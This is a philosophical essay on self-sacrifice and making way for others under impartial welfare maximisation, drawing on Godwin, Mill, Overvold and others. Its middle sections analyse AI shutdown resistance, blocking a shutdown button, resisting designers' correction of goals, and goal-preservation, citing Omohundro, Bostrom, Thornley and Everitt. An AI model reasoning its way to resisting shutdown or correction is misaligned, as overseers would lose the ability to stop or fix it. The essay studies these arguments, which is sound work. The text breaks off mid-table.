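# Would an impartial welfare maximiser give itself up? Self-sacrifice, displacement and Bernard Williams's objection

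## What an impartial welfare maximiser is

An impartial welfare maximiser is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected total welfare and counts its own welfare exactly as much as anyone else's. The idea comes from utilitarianism, the family of moral theories on which everyone ought to make lives go as well as possible overall. No pure example is known, but philosophers find the idea useful for considering an old question on its own: when should an agent that cares equally about everyone, itself included, make way for someone who would do more good?

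William Godwin, an English novelist and political philosopher, posed a famous early version of the question in his *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice*, first published in 1793. The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive's *William Godwin* reprints the passage. The palace of the archbishop of Cambrai is on fire, and either the archbishop, François Fénelon, or his valet can be saved, but not both. Fénelon has just conceived *Telemachus*, a book that Godwin credited with curing thousands of readers of error and vice. Godwin thought the archbishop should plainly be saved. He gave the same answer when he imagined himself as the valet: "I ought to have chosen to die, rather than Fenelon should have died." He also gave it when he imagined the valet as his own brother, father or benefactor, and asked what magic there is in the pronoun "my".

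Godwin had two reasons for preferring Archbishop Fénelon to his valet. He thought Fénelon's higher faculties made him capable of a more refined happiness, a view that now seems hard to defend. He also considered the benefit to readers of Fénelon's *Telemachus* and to the people those readers would go on to help. This second reason doesn't depend on whose happiness is more refined, and it would have favoured the valet if he had been the one about to write the book.

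### Welfare, impartiality and the sum

Welfare is how well a being's life goes *for that being*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but isn't good for the painting. Similarly, a gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive it, but it may or may not be good for the giver. An act can therefore be admirable and still leave the person who did it worse off, which is what makes self-sacrifice possible. Welfare can also be negative. Someone in terrible agony that will never ease has a life that is worse for them than no life.

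Philosophers disagree about what welfare is. Hedonists hold that it is the balance of pleasure over pain, while preference theorists hold that it is getting what one wants, whether or not that brings pleasure. Most arguments about making way for others apply equally on either theory, but the theories have different implications when someone tampers with what an agent wants.

Henry Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, counted the welfare of every being capable of pleasure and pain, and believed that Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the founders of the utilitarian school, had done the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common view today is that a single account of welfare applies to every individual whose life can go well or badly. Those individuals include animals and perhaps some AI systems.

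Impartiality here means counting equal amounts of welfare equally, whoever has them, including the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people are impartial only towards particular groups and in particular respects. A professor with five children may care for all five equally, put them ahead of other people's children, and still judge job candidates without favour. The maximiser is impartial towards every being that has welfare, but only in the weight it gives to each unit of that welfare. It need not treat everyone the same, so it can give equal weight to the welfare of Godwin's valet and archbishop while treating the two very differently.

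Sidgwick argued for this kind of impartiality by analogy with prudence. A prudent person does not prefer a smaller good today to a greater good next year merely because today comes first, since both are parts of one life. Sidgwick thought that the goods of different individuals are likewise parts of a universal good, and that no one's good is more important than anyone else's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". He added a second principle, that a rational being ought to aim at good generally, not just at part of it. From these he derived a duty to regard another person's good as much as one's own, except where one judges it to be smaller, or harder to know or to bring about. He thought both principles were as self-evident as an axiom of arithmetic.

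An obvious objection is that the same person lives through today and next year, but nobody lives through both the valet's life and the archbishop's, so nobody experiences both the loss to one and the gain to the other. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, from an online textbook on utilitarianism, concedes much of this in its reply. It treats your happiness and mine as distinct goods of equal weight, so a benefit to you may outweigh a harm to me without cancelling it, and the harm remains regrettable for my sake. If that is right, the impartial maximiser can choose its own death and still regard it as a real loss, which is a more recognisable state of mind than indifference.

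Total utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that yields the greatest sum of welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks the classic version into eleven claims. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a philosopher can drop some and keep others. The argument about giving oneself up needs the claims that only consequences matter, that everyone's welfare counts equally, and that the agent should pick what is best rather than what is good enough, but it does not need hedonism. It also matters that welfare is totalled rather than averaged, because a total can rise either when existing beings fare better or when new beings with good lives come into existence.

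Agents seldom know what their acts will lead to, so the maximiser works with expected welfare, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of the same textbook, compares a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives with a 50% chance of saving 150. The long shot wins, by an expected 100 lives to 75. Write $w_i$ for the welfare of being $i$, taken as zero in any outcome where $i$ never exists, and $A$ for the agent. The expected value of an act $a$ is then

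$$V(a) = E[w_A \mid a] + \sum_{i \neq A} E[w_i \mid a]$$

and the agent does whichever act has the highest $V$. Its own welfare is the term at the front, which carries no special multiplier. I have pulled it out of the sum only to make it visible.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the valet and the archbishop in the fire each have 30 units of welfare ahead of them. In the rest of his life the valet would bring 20 units to other people, and the archbishop, with his book, would bring 500. Saving the valet is worth 50 units and saving the archbishop 530. The two men's own prospects are equal, so the benefit to the archbishop's readers determines whom to save. If there were no book and the archbishop would bring others only 15 units, the totals would be 50 and 45, and the maximiser ought to save the valet.

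An impartial maximiser would not take a loss of 10 to give a friend 9, although that would be generous by ordinary standards. This matters because people often picture the utilitarian as someone with a taste for self-denial. *What Utilitarianism Is*, the second chapter of Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861), asks the agent to be as impartial between himself and others as a benevolent spectator with no stake in the matter, which rules out giving his own happiness either more or less weight than theirs. Mill honoured people who give up their happiness to increase the happiness in the world, but he regarded a sacrifice that adds nothing to the total as wasted, and he compared the person who makes it to an ascetic on a pillar.

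### Three roles in one sum

The agent has three roles in this calculation. It is a *welfare subject*, since its own welfare counts. It is a *cause* of other beings' welfare, through what it does for them. It is also the *holder of the aim*, since it wants the total to be high. Whether it would give itself up depends on which role we have in mind.

As a welfare subject, the agent contributes one term, $w_A$, which is a small part of the total in a world of eight billion people. If only this role counted, the agent would give itself up whenever others stood to gain more than it lost. An artificial agent without welfare would have nothing to lose in this role.

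An impartial welfare maximiser also affects everyone else's welfare, and this usually gives it a far stronger reason to stay alive than its own welfare does. Godwin wrote that he held his person as a trust on behalf of mankind. He therefore thought he normally had a duty to keep his body and mind in the best condition for service, and he observed that a person can nearly always do more good in twenty years than in one. He thought justice required him to be "content to die" only in the extraordinary case where his death would do more for the general good than his life. This reason for surviving is instrumental, meaning that survival matters only because it serves a further aim. Such a reason can be very strong and still lapse as soon as someone appears who would do the work better but cannot do it while the agent remains.

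An agent can be devoted to an aim without wanting to be around to pursue it, though it is natural to assume otherwise. A scientist who wants malaria gone gets everything she wanted if a rival eradicates it, whereas a scientist who wants to be the person who eradicates it has lost. The impartial maximiser is like the first scientist. Its aim is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls agent-neutral, meaning that which outcome is better does not depend on whose perspective one takes, and nothing in the aim refers to the agent that holds it. When the maximiser dies for a greater total of welfare, it gives up its own welfare and its future usefulness, but its aim is better served than if it had survived.

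The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that no human being could be so detached from what they live for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) adds that agents who shared this one project and had no others would be parts of a single super-agent, like a swarm of bees.

### Four things an agent can lose

The phrase "giving itself up" also doesn't specify what the maximiser gives up. Suppose a doctor who runs a country's vaccination programme is an impartial maximiser.

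She might give a kidney to a stranger. That costs her some welfare and leaves the rest of her life much as it was.

She might go into an outbreak and die there, losing both her future welfare and her usefulness. But death could also end her usefulness without making her worse off. If she already had an illness that would bring her only agony, dying would spare her a future of negative welfare, but the programme would still lose her.

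Or she might hand the programme over to a better administrator. This is displacement without any loss of welfare, since she loses power to another agent but may well be happier. An impartial maximiser has no reason to mind this as long as the successor really is better. People in her position often do mind, because they want the job as well as the results.

Finally, somebody might change the doctor's aims, through clever persuasion or a drug, so that she cares only about the children of her own region. She is still alive, contented and in charge. On a hedonist theory, she may have lost nothing. On a preference theory, whether she has lost anything depends on whether her former wants still count. *Utilitarianism and Interests* separates what is in one's interests from what one is interested in. The distinction is useful here because the doctor has lost interest in distant children, which need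 not be against her interests.

By her original aim, though, this painless change could easily be the worst of the four. It would leave her post occupied by someone who will use it for something else, whereas if she died, another person with the same aim might fill it. She would therefore resist the change harder than she would resist dying, unless she had reason to think total welfare would be higher with her aims changed. In that case, consistency would require her to give up her aims as well.

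### What it would do and what it ought to do

An impartial maximiser will make way if it believes that doing so has the higher expected total welfare. This prediction follows from the definition and does not depend on any moral argument. Whether the agent *ought* to make way depends on whether total utilitarianism, or something near it, is true. A reader can therefore accept the prediction and still think the agent badly mistaken. Someone who accepts the obligation can also expect that hardly any human being will meet it.

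The same slide from a claim about behaviour to a claim about value appears in the history of hedonism. Psychological hedonism holds that people always pursue what they expect to bring them the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, while evaluative hedonism holds that welfare consists in this balance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some readers have taken Bentham to be deriving the second from the first. The conduct of an imagined maximiser is no better as a foundation for ethics. Sidgwick did offer a little evidence on the moral question. He expected that a "plain man", asked whether it would be right to seek his own happiness by sacrificing another's greater happiness, with no gain to anyone else, would say no without hesitating. This was a guess, and even if it was correct, the plain man was only rejecting selfishness when little was at stake, not agreeing to burn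 to death to save an author.

"Ought" can be meant more or less strongly. *Types of Utilitarianism* gives the example of Sophie, who must choose between saving nobody, saving 999 people at great personal sacrifice, and saving 1,000 at an even greater one. Maximising utilitarianism implies that saving the 999 is wrong, which is counterintuitive. Satisficing utilitarians hold that an act is right if it produces enough welfare, so Sophie may stop at 999. Scalar utilitarians rank the options from better to worse without classing any as right or wrong. Richard Yetter Chappell, who co-wrote the chapter, thinks that all three views can be true of different senses of "ought". Utilitarians can therefore agree that the best act would be for an agent to give itself up, but disagree about whether refusing would be wrong.

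Almost all utilitarians advise against running the calculation in daily life. Chappell and his co-authors distinguish a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is how a person chooses. They know of no one who has defended using the utilitarian calculation as both. The calculation is slow and error-prone, and following familiar rules against lying and killing usually leads to better results. A human utilitarian who follows such rules is therefore not an impartial maximiser in the strict sense, and what a strict maximiser would do is weak evidence about what the human will do.

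An impartial welfare maximiser gives everyone's welfare the same weight, so it makes no difference whether a loss falls on the agent or on somebody else. Godwin accepted this. By his reasoning, the valet should choose his own death, and a rescuer should leave the valet to burn even if the valet is the rescuer's father. Most people will see a large difference between these cases, because the valet who chooses to die has consented to his death and the father has not. The difference grows with the number of other people who die. In the thought experiments about aliens who would improve the world by removing humanity, a human who helps them gives up her own life and those of some eight billion other people.

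## When the calculation tells the agent to make way

Suppose the doctor who runs the vaccination programme meets an administrator who could run it better. If she stays, the total will be 110 units of welfare, 10 of them her own and 100 other people's. The administrator shares her aim and would bring the total to 142. The changeover would lose 15 units, because some clinics will close for a month and some staff will leave. That still leaves 127, which is more than 110, so as an impartial maximiser she should go.

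The 127 already includes whatever welfare she has left, whether she would enjoy her retirement or die, though which of these happens matters to whether going is a sacrifice. The margin is fairly small. If the changeover reduced total welfare by more than 32 units, she should stay. Favouring herself could also change the decision. If going meant her death and she counted her own welfare three times over, staying would come to 130.

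All this assumes she knows that the administrator shares her aim. Usually she could only think it likely. Suppose a successor with other aims would leave a total of minus 50, perhaps by selling the vaccine and giving out a harmful fake. If $p$ is her confidence that the aim is shared, going beats staying when

$$127p - 50(1-p) > 110, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{160}{177} \approx 0.90.$$

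At 85% confidence, going is worth only about 100. She should stay, even though she thinks the administrator would very probably do better, because a good handover gains 17 units and a bad one loses 160. With different stakes, the confidence threshold for going rises to about 0.98 if the wrong successor would leave a total of minus 1,000, and falls to about 0.29 if the right one would bring the total to 500 after costs.

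A maximiser just below the threshold should also consider gathering more evidence before deciding to stay. If the doctor is 85% confident and could find out for certain before deciding, she would go in the good case and stay in the bad one, for an expected total of about 124, which is 14 more than if she stayed without finding out. She therefore has reason to give up as many as 14 units for references, a trial period or a power of recall.

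### Why the same agent protects itself

The doctor who would step aside for this administrator also has good reason to be careful when she crosses the road. If she died and nobody took over, the total might be zero. A precaution that uses 5 units and cuts the chance of that by ten percentage points saves an expected 11. Her survival adds to her aim 110 minus the total that would be achieved without her. This is 110 when nobody would replace her and minus 17 when the good administrator is waiting.

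The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the general case for expecting AI systems to protect themselves. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess robot that picks whichever action leads to the most chess. If someone switches it off, it plays no more games, so being switched off scores very badly and the robot will try to prevent it, even if it has no fear of death or instinct for survival.

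The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains that he called an instrumental goal convergent if achieving it would make an agent more likely to succeed at a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Self-preservation is perhaps the most obvious candidate, since "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

But somebody else can fetch the coffee if the robot is switched off. The chess robot has such a strong reason to survive partly because only its own games count, whereas an impartial maximiser wants the most welfare, whoever produces it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow allows for this in his model of a superintelligent agent. Humans can want to die or never to have been born, so Gallow assumes that the agent's goal, too, can be achieved when the agent doesn't exist.

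Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, expected systems to copy themselves or create proxies that could carry on their aims, which would make the loss of any one copy less catastrophic. He thought each would usually still want to preserve itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to the aim than of anyone else's. As with the doctor's 0.90 threshold, the case for self-preservation depends on how far the agent trusts its replacement.

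In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers an agent that can block its shutdown button from being pressed, leave the button alone, or press it. He assumes, among other things, that the agent has transitive preferences, plans by working backwards from what it expects to choose later, and doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. He proves that such an agent will block the button if it prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running, and press it if it prefers what it expects after shutdown. An artificial maximiser facing the doctor's numbers would therefore press its own button at 95% confidence in the successor, which is above the threshold, and block it at 85%, which is below. People who want to be able to switch such an agent off can't rely on it to let them, even though it is entirely unselfish.

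Several recent papers question how far these arguments apply. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many final goals, and its survival may help with one but hinder another. He adds that many goals would fare badly in a catastrophe, so an agent whose continued operation would cause one may have no reason to resist being stopped. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to treating an intelligent agent as a single optimiser whose one overriding goal determines everything else it pursues. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that an agent could value keeping its options open, but not enough to cause an existential catastrophe to do so.

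The impartial maximiser has one goal by definition, so the complaint about single-minded optimisers shows only that real agents may not resemble it. Thorstad's point about catastrophe, however, does apply to the maximiser. If the doctor's programme were poisoning people, her aim would give her a reason to want it stopped, and to want herself stopped too if necessary.

Self-preservation also depends on the form of an agent's preferences. Thorstad discusses work by Cullen and colleagues, who train simple agents to have no preference between futures in which they run for different lengths of time. In one of his examples, an agent collects coins on a grid and can extend the game from two steps to five by moving onto a button. The trained agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one, however many coins the long one offers. Such an agent has no drive to preserve itself, but it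 also wouldn't make way for a successor because the successor was better, since it never compares what it would achieve by running longer with what it would achieve by stopping sooner.

### Keeping the aim

Omohundro thought that systems would protect their aims as well as their hardware, since "the best way to maximize your utility is to maximize your utility". If an agent that loves books lets someone give it a taste for burning them, it will later work against what it now wants. For the same reason, the doctor would resist a drug that changed her aims.

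Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalised this argument and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. At each step, their agent chooses an action in the world and can also choose its next utility function, the rule that scores how well things are going. Scores run from 0 to 1 per step, and each step counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, so a score of $u$ at every step for ever adds up to $u/(1-\gamma)$.

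This example uses $\gamma = 0.9$ and invented scores. While the agent works at its original aim, outcomes score 0.6 per step. It could instead rewrite its utility function to give every situation a perfect 1. It would then stop working at its original aim, and outcomes would score 0.1 per step by the original standard.

| Kind of agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later choices to follow | Value of keeping the aim | Value of rewriting it |
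|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the aim it will have then | either its present or its altered policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | the aim it has now | its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | the aim it has now | its altered policy | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent, whose name has nothing to do with pleasure as a theory of welfare, rewrites its aim because it counts the perfect scores that the new aim will give it. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might then care only about surviving to keep getting those scores, although it might equally not care whether anyone shuts it down. The ignorant agent is indifferent to rewriting its aim because it doesn't realise that this will change what it does, so it may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent reliably avoids harmful changes. Everitt and colleagues prove that if it starts out choosing optimally, every policy it actually adopts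 will keep choosing optimally by the original aim.

They call part of this result "nearly tautological", and it depends heavily on its assumptions. The agent has to know which of its actions will modify it. The model covers only changes the agent makes to itself, not changes other people make to it. What the agent observes can't depend on how it has modified itself, so nobody else can notice the change and react. Under the theorem, the agent keeps its original aim whether or not that aim was a good one. If the designers made a mistake and want to correct it, the realistic agent will resist.

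Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. They argue that someone who abandons a goal on Monday and does nothing about it on Tuesday has never failed to pursue a goal she had at the time. A critic in a LessWrong discussion of the paper replied with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest and never finish. According to the critic, Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows that she won't get one.

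Another participant in that discussion separated two kinds of agent. If $V_t(s)$ is how good state $s$ is according to the goal held at time $t$, and $t_0$ is now, an agent might maximise either

$$E\Big[\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)\Big] \quad \text{or} \quad E\Big[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\Big].$$

The agent on the left judges every later state by its current goal and will protect that goal. The agent on the right judges each state by whatever goal it has by then, and would be willing to switch to one that is easy to achieve. Southan accepted that AI systems may be of the first kind, but didn't think instrumental rationality alone requires this. He gave the example of Ally, an altruist who treats everyone's interests exactly as her own, and said he would need an explanation of why she should protect her goal.

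Ally's case can be explained if she is an impartial maximiser, because such an agent ranks whole futures by their total welfare. A child who will go unvaccinated on Tuesday counts on Monday, whatever Ally will care about by Tuesday. Southan and his co-authors are right that this comes from what she aims at, not from simply having a goal. Agents may still have a weaker general tendency to preserve their desires. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds such a bias in an agent with randomly selected desires, though he says it makes the agent only somewhat more likely not to want them changed.

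### Three rivals

The easiest case is a rival who shares the doctor's aim and has more skill. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists a similar case among its exceptions to self-preservation, in which the less capable of two AIs with the same goals may decide to destroy itself so that the stronger can take control. This would be sensible among impartial maximisers, but destruction is usually unnecessary. The fire in Cambrai forced a choice because only one man could get out. If the doctor and the better administrator can both work, the doctor should hand over the programme and take the most useful remaining job.

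Skill counts against a rival with a different aim, since a capable thief will steal more vaccine than a clumsy one. Even so, an impartial maximiser cares about the rival's results and has no interest in the purity of the motive. A vain administrator who wants a statue, and who knows that only the end of measles will get him one, may well produce the 127. She could let him take over while watching for the day when he finds an easier way to get the statue. (A rival might also have a claim because it would *enjoy* more welfare than she does, which raises separate problems.)

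The rival who shares her aim but disagrees about the facts is more interesting. Suppose he wants to vaccinate the cities first and she wants to start with the villages. If she is right, her plan yields 110 and his yields 60. If he is right, his yields 127 and hers 40. Judged by her own beliefs, he looks almost as dangerous as someone with a bad aim. Yet if $q$ is her confidence that he is right, his plan is better when

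$$127q + 60(1-q) > 40q + 110(1-q),$$

which holds once $q$ passes 50/137, or about 0.36. She should follow his plan even while she thinks that he is probably wrong.

She can follow his plan without giving him her job. Since they want the same thing, they should welcome the same evidence, and if he persuades her, she can send the vaccine to the cities herself and avoid the disruption of a changeover. She has reason to make way only if she expects him to keep being right in disputes that she can't settle in time, or if he can carry out the plan and she can't.

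Thorstad argues that when people ask an artificial agent to shut down, they give it evidence that carrying on may be disastrous. Suppose the agent puts a 1% chance on its work leading to total welfare of minus 1,000, expects a total of 110 otherwise, and would leave a total of zero if it stopped. Carrying on therefore has an expected total of about 99. Now its overseers ask it to stop. If they would do so 90% of the time when disaster was coming and 5% of the time when it wasn't, the agent should raise its estimate of the chance of disaster to about 15%. The expected total from carrying on is then about minus 61, so the agent should stop without being forced.

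But if the overseers would have asked just as often either way, the agent learns nothing new from the request and should carry on. It defers to the overseers because of their information and gives no weight to their authority as such. Thorstad notes that agents might also care about respecting people's preferences for their own sake. A strict impartial maximiser can do so only to the extent that having one's preferences respected is part of welfare.

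### Why an agent may overrate itself

An agent may be surer of its own commitment than of other agents', as Omohundro remarks, without being justified in that confidence. In the original calculation, the doctor was certain of her own aim but unsure of the administrator's. Suppose instead that she doubts herself as much as she doubts him, and that a doctor with corrupted aims would also leave a total of minus 50. Staying is then worth $110p - 50(1-p)$ and going is worth $127p - 50(1-p)$, so going is better at any $p$ above zero. The original threshold of 0.90 came entirely from the difference in trust. If she has even 5% doubt about her own aim, the threshold falls to about 0.86.

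The doctor can reasonably trust herself somewhat more than an administrator she has perhaps met twice, because she has watched herself work for years. But she is using her own judgement to check that same judgement. If power had slowly changed what she cared about, she would find that she was faithfully serving her present aim and report that all was well. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would also pass this check if its aim were badly specified.

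A simpler mistake is to ignore the good a replacement would do. A surgeon who saves a thousand lives may think that a thousand more people would die if she retired, but if her replacement would save 950, only fifty more would die. Godwin, who thought he had a duty to keep himself fit for the service of mankind, was open to this error, as is anyone whose best argument for staying is how much good they do.

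### Threats, and aims best served indirectly

An agent can also be too ready to make way. Anyone who wants the doctor's post has a reason to pretend to share her aim, so their assurances should only slightly raise her confidence that they do. Threats are harder to deal with, because she may do worse by giving in even when every step of her reasoning is correct.

Suppose a militia threatens to burn down clinics unless the doctor hands the programme to its own man. The total would be 110 units if she kept the programme and no clinics were burned, 60 under the militia's man, and 30 if she refused and the militia carried out its threat. Once threatened, an impartial maximiser hands over the programme. But if the militia knows that she decides this way, it can take the programme just by sending a threat. If it knew that she would always refuse, it would have little to gain from burning clinics.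 If there is still a one in ten chance that it would threaten her and burn them anyway, the expected total is 102 for a doctor who always refuses and 60 for one who always gives in. Refusing is the better policy as long as that chance is below 62.5%.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit examined cases with this structure in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of them, which he named after the economist Thomas Schelling, an armed robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot the man's children. The man swallows a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a while. He tells the robber that he loves his children and therefore wants them killed. It was rational for him to make himself irrational, because threats can no longer influence him and the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out.

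Parfit called a theory indirectly self-defeating if people who try to achieve the aims it sets achieve them less well than they would with other motives. He thought this could be true of consequentialism but denied that this would refute the theory. If total welfare will be higher when people love strongly and firmly refuse to do certain things, then by consequentialist standards they should acquire these dispositions. In his example, Clare benefits her own child when she could have given a stranger a much greater benefit. On the consequentialist view she acts wrongly. But she acts from a love that it would have been wrong for her to lose, because the world goes better when parents love their children, so Parfit called this blameless wrongdoing.

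Something similar would be true of a doctor who made herself unable to yield to threats. If the militia burned the clinics anyway, her refusal would be the worse choice on the day, even though it came from the better policy. She would also no longer be an impartial maximiser in the strict sense. Omohundro allowed for this possibility in his talk, crediting Carl Shulman with the observation that an agent in a conflict might change its utility function to value retribution even to its own detriment, and then show the other side the change. Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the agent's observations don't depend on its modifications, whereas a deterrent works only if somebody notices it.

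To refuse threats, the agent must also be able to recognise them. A minister who tells the doctor that her staff will strike if she stays may be organising the strike or just passing on the news. She should listen to him unless he is organising it, but in that case he has good reason to present his threat as news.

### An aim that moves with the population

Preference utilitarians, who want people's preferences satisfied as far as possible, can have aims that conflict with those of their future selves. Wei Dai's *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* begins with a question from an online forum about whether it would be easier to change people's preferences than to change the universe. An AI that adds up the satisfaction of everyone who exists at any time in a possible history might kill the present population and create people who are easier to please. To avoid this, Wei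 Dai considers an AI that counts only the people who exist when it decides. But people are born and die, so this AI's aim keeps changing.

Suppose a hundred people live in a valley and want it to stay forest permanently. In fifty years, a hundred and fifty different people will live there and want it farmed. The AI serves whoever is alive, and an outcome scores one point for each person it serves whose wish about the valley comes true. If the AI lets its aim shift to the new residents, it will cut down the trees in fifty years, which scores zero by its present aim. If it rewrites its aim now so that it always serves the people alive today, the forest survives and the score is 100. Rewriting has no downside by its present aim, so the AI has reason to do it at once. If it waited fifty years, it would have just as good a reason to fix its aim on the new residents.

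Everitt and colleagues describe the same incentive in systems that learn their values. If learning changes the utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. Again, the argument depends on which goal the agent uses to judge the future. One commenter on Wei Dai's post objected that "current utility function" is ambiguous when the function changes with time. An AI whose constant aim was to serve whoever was alive at the time would have no reason to freeze the list of people it serves.

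Fixing the date makes the agent consistent but not impartial. People born later would count only as far as those alive at the chosen moment happened to care about them, and Wei Dai doubted that any utilitarian would want one arbitrary generation to shape the whole future. In the valley, an agent that counted everyone who ever lives there would choose farming, by 150 to 100. Its estimate of what people would want would change as they were born and died, but its aim wouldn't, so it would have no need to bind its later self. However, it would again have an incentive to fill the valley with people who are easily pleased. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, tries to remove an incentive of this kind by having an AI evaluate outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at a different time, but the AI's designers must then decide whose perspective to use.

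## What counts as self-sacrifice

Self-sacrifice means knowingly accepting a loss of one's own welfare for the sake of something else. The doctor who makes way for a better administrator sacrifices herself only if she will be worse off than if she had stayed. Otherwise, she is just changing jobs. One popular theory of welfare implies that nobody who acts freely and with full information can lose out in this way, even by dying for others.

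The philosopher Mark Overvold (1980), in *Self-Interest and the Concept of Self-Sacrifice*, used this result as an objection to the theory. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. What is best for a person is whatever that person would most want, all things considered, if fully informed.
2. A person who acts voluntarily does what he or she most wants to do.
3. Self-sacrifice is voluntary, and the person knows what it will cost.
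4. So anyone who seems to sacrifice themselves is doing what they most want with full information, and the theory counts this as best for them.
5. But self-sacrifice has to be worse for the person than something else they could have done.
6. So self-sacrifice is impossible.

The impartial maximiser is an extreme case, since the theory implies that it loses nothing by dying for the greatest total of welfare.

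One objection to the second premise is that people often act from duty, against their wants. Overvold replied that he was using "want" for any motive, including a sense of duty. This makes the second premise hard to deny but the first less attractive, because it is odd to think that whatever moves a person to act must also be good for that person.

Fewer acts count as self-sacrifice under the fifth premise than in everyday speech. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, notes that it excludes someone who gives up a small good now to get a larger one later. It also excludes a donor who would have felt so guilty about keeping the money that giving it away left her better off. He thinks she still deserves praise for her generosity but hasn't literally sacrificed anything.

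Most replies therefore dispute the first premise. Richard Brandt, an American philosopher whose theory was among those Overvold criticised, came to agree that some of a person's desires must have no bearing on that person's welfare.

### The father who dies for his sons

Overvold's main example is a man who wants, more than anything else, to send his four sons to an expensive college. He isn't rich, and his only real asset is a large life insurance policy. He kills himself and makes it look like an accident, and his sons go to college and have happy lives. Heathwood adds that the father knew, when he chose, that if he lived he would get over his guilt about the college and have a long and satisfying life. It seems obvious that he gave up a good life for his sons. But he wanted to die for them more than he wanted to live, so the theory implies that dying was best for him.

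Overvold's solution was to count only desires for things that can't happen unless the person exists at the time. The sons can go to college after their father is dead, so his wish that they should go doesn't count. Without that wish he would have chosen to live, so dying was against his interests. The solution depends on a distinction between who has a desire and what the desire is for, which Moran (2025) discusses in connection with Joseph Butler, an English bishop who argued that people do not act only from self-love. The father has the desire, but it is for something to happen to his sons.

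Overvold's account has a loophole, which he tried to close in a later paper in Miller and William H. Williams's *The Limits of Utilitarianism* (1982). A man's wish for his *present wife* to be happy can come true only while he is alive, since afterwards she would be his widow. Similarly, one could redescribe the father's wish as a wish that *he* should send his sons to college. Overvold's answer was to ask what a person would want if his only desires were those that essentially involve himself. The redescribed wish counts if the father would still want to be the man who sent his sons to college, perhaps because he likes the credit, but not if he would no longer care about sending them. The same test distinguishes a scientist who wants to be the person who eradicates malaria from one who just wants it eradicated.

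Heathwood objects that Overvold's restriction excludes too much. If I want my team to win tonight more than anything, and it wins, the evening has gone well for me in at least that respect, even though the team could have won without me. Brandt also found the restriction counterintuitive in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, but by then he had given up the desire theory altogether.

Heathwood keeps all the desires but changes how the theory uses them. He judges each possible life by how far it would satisfy the desires the father would have during it, rather than by which life the father prefers when he chooses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dying scores 40 because the sons go to college, minus 10 for the desires the father's death frustrates. Living scores minus 60 for his disappointment and guilt about the college, plus 200 for everything else he would come to want and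 get. The totals are 30 and 140, so the father gives up 110 units by dying, even though he prefers to die.

On Heathwood's view, a father who vividly understood these numbers need not prefer the longer life. Heathwood gives the example of a good Samaritan to whom an evil genius offers two options. She can have a life of decadence, with a taste for decadence, while everyone else is miserable. Or she can have a life of toil that she hates, while everyone else flourishes. In either life, she won't care how others fare. She knows that the first would satisfy far more of her desires, but she chooses the second because she is benevolent now.

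Theories of welfare that don't rely on desire can easily count the father's act as self-sacrifice. A hedonist can say that he gave up decades of pleasure. Overvold considered this answer, but thought that knowledge, power and achievement also benefit people. Objective theories hold that such things are good for a person even if they bring no pleasure and the person doesn't want them. On this view, the father loses years of health, friendship and achievement, though he also gains something if being a devoted parent is one of these goods.

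Connie Rosati (2009) disputed Overvold's account of sacrifice instead of the theory of welfare. Carbonell quotes her as saying that the key is "to put the self back into the sacrifice". If self-sacrifice is a loss to the self, the father's death counts as self-sacrifice regardless of which life was better for him on balance. Carbonell describes a related class of "sacrifices of self", which significantly change or damage the self. She argues that these can't be reduced to losses of welfare and are very hard to compare with other losses. In *Three Papers in Ethics*, Appel (2021) rejects the earlier proposals and defends another analysis of self-sacrifice, which he thinks is compatible with counting every desire.

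If Carbonell is right, the term $w_A$ in the maximiser's calculation leaves out part of what the agent loses. The drug that painlessly changed the doctor's aims may not have reduced her welfare, but it took away much of what made her the person she was. A strict maximiser would count that loss only insofar as it affected welfare.

### An agent that wants only the general good

Now imagine that the doctor's only desire is for total welfare to be as high as possible. She goes into an outbreak and dies there, because this raises the total. Whether she makes a sacrifice depends on the theory.

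| Theory | Does the father make a sacrifice? | Does the doctor? |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare is whatever one most wants on full information | No | No |
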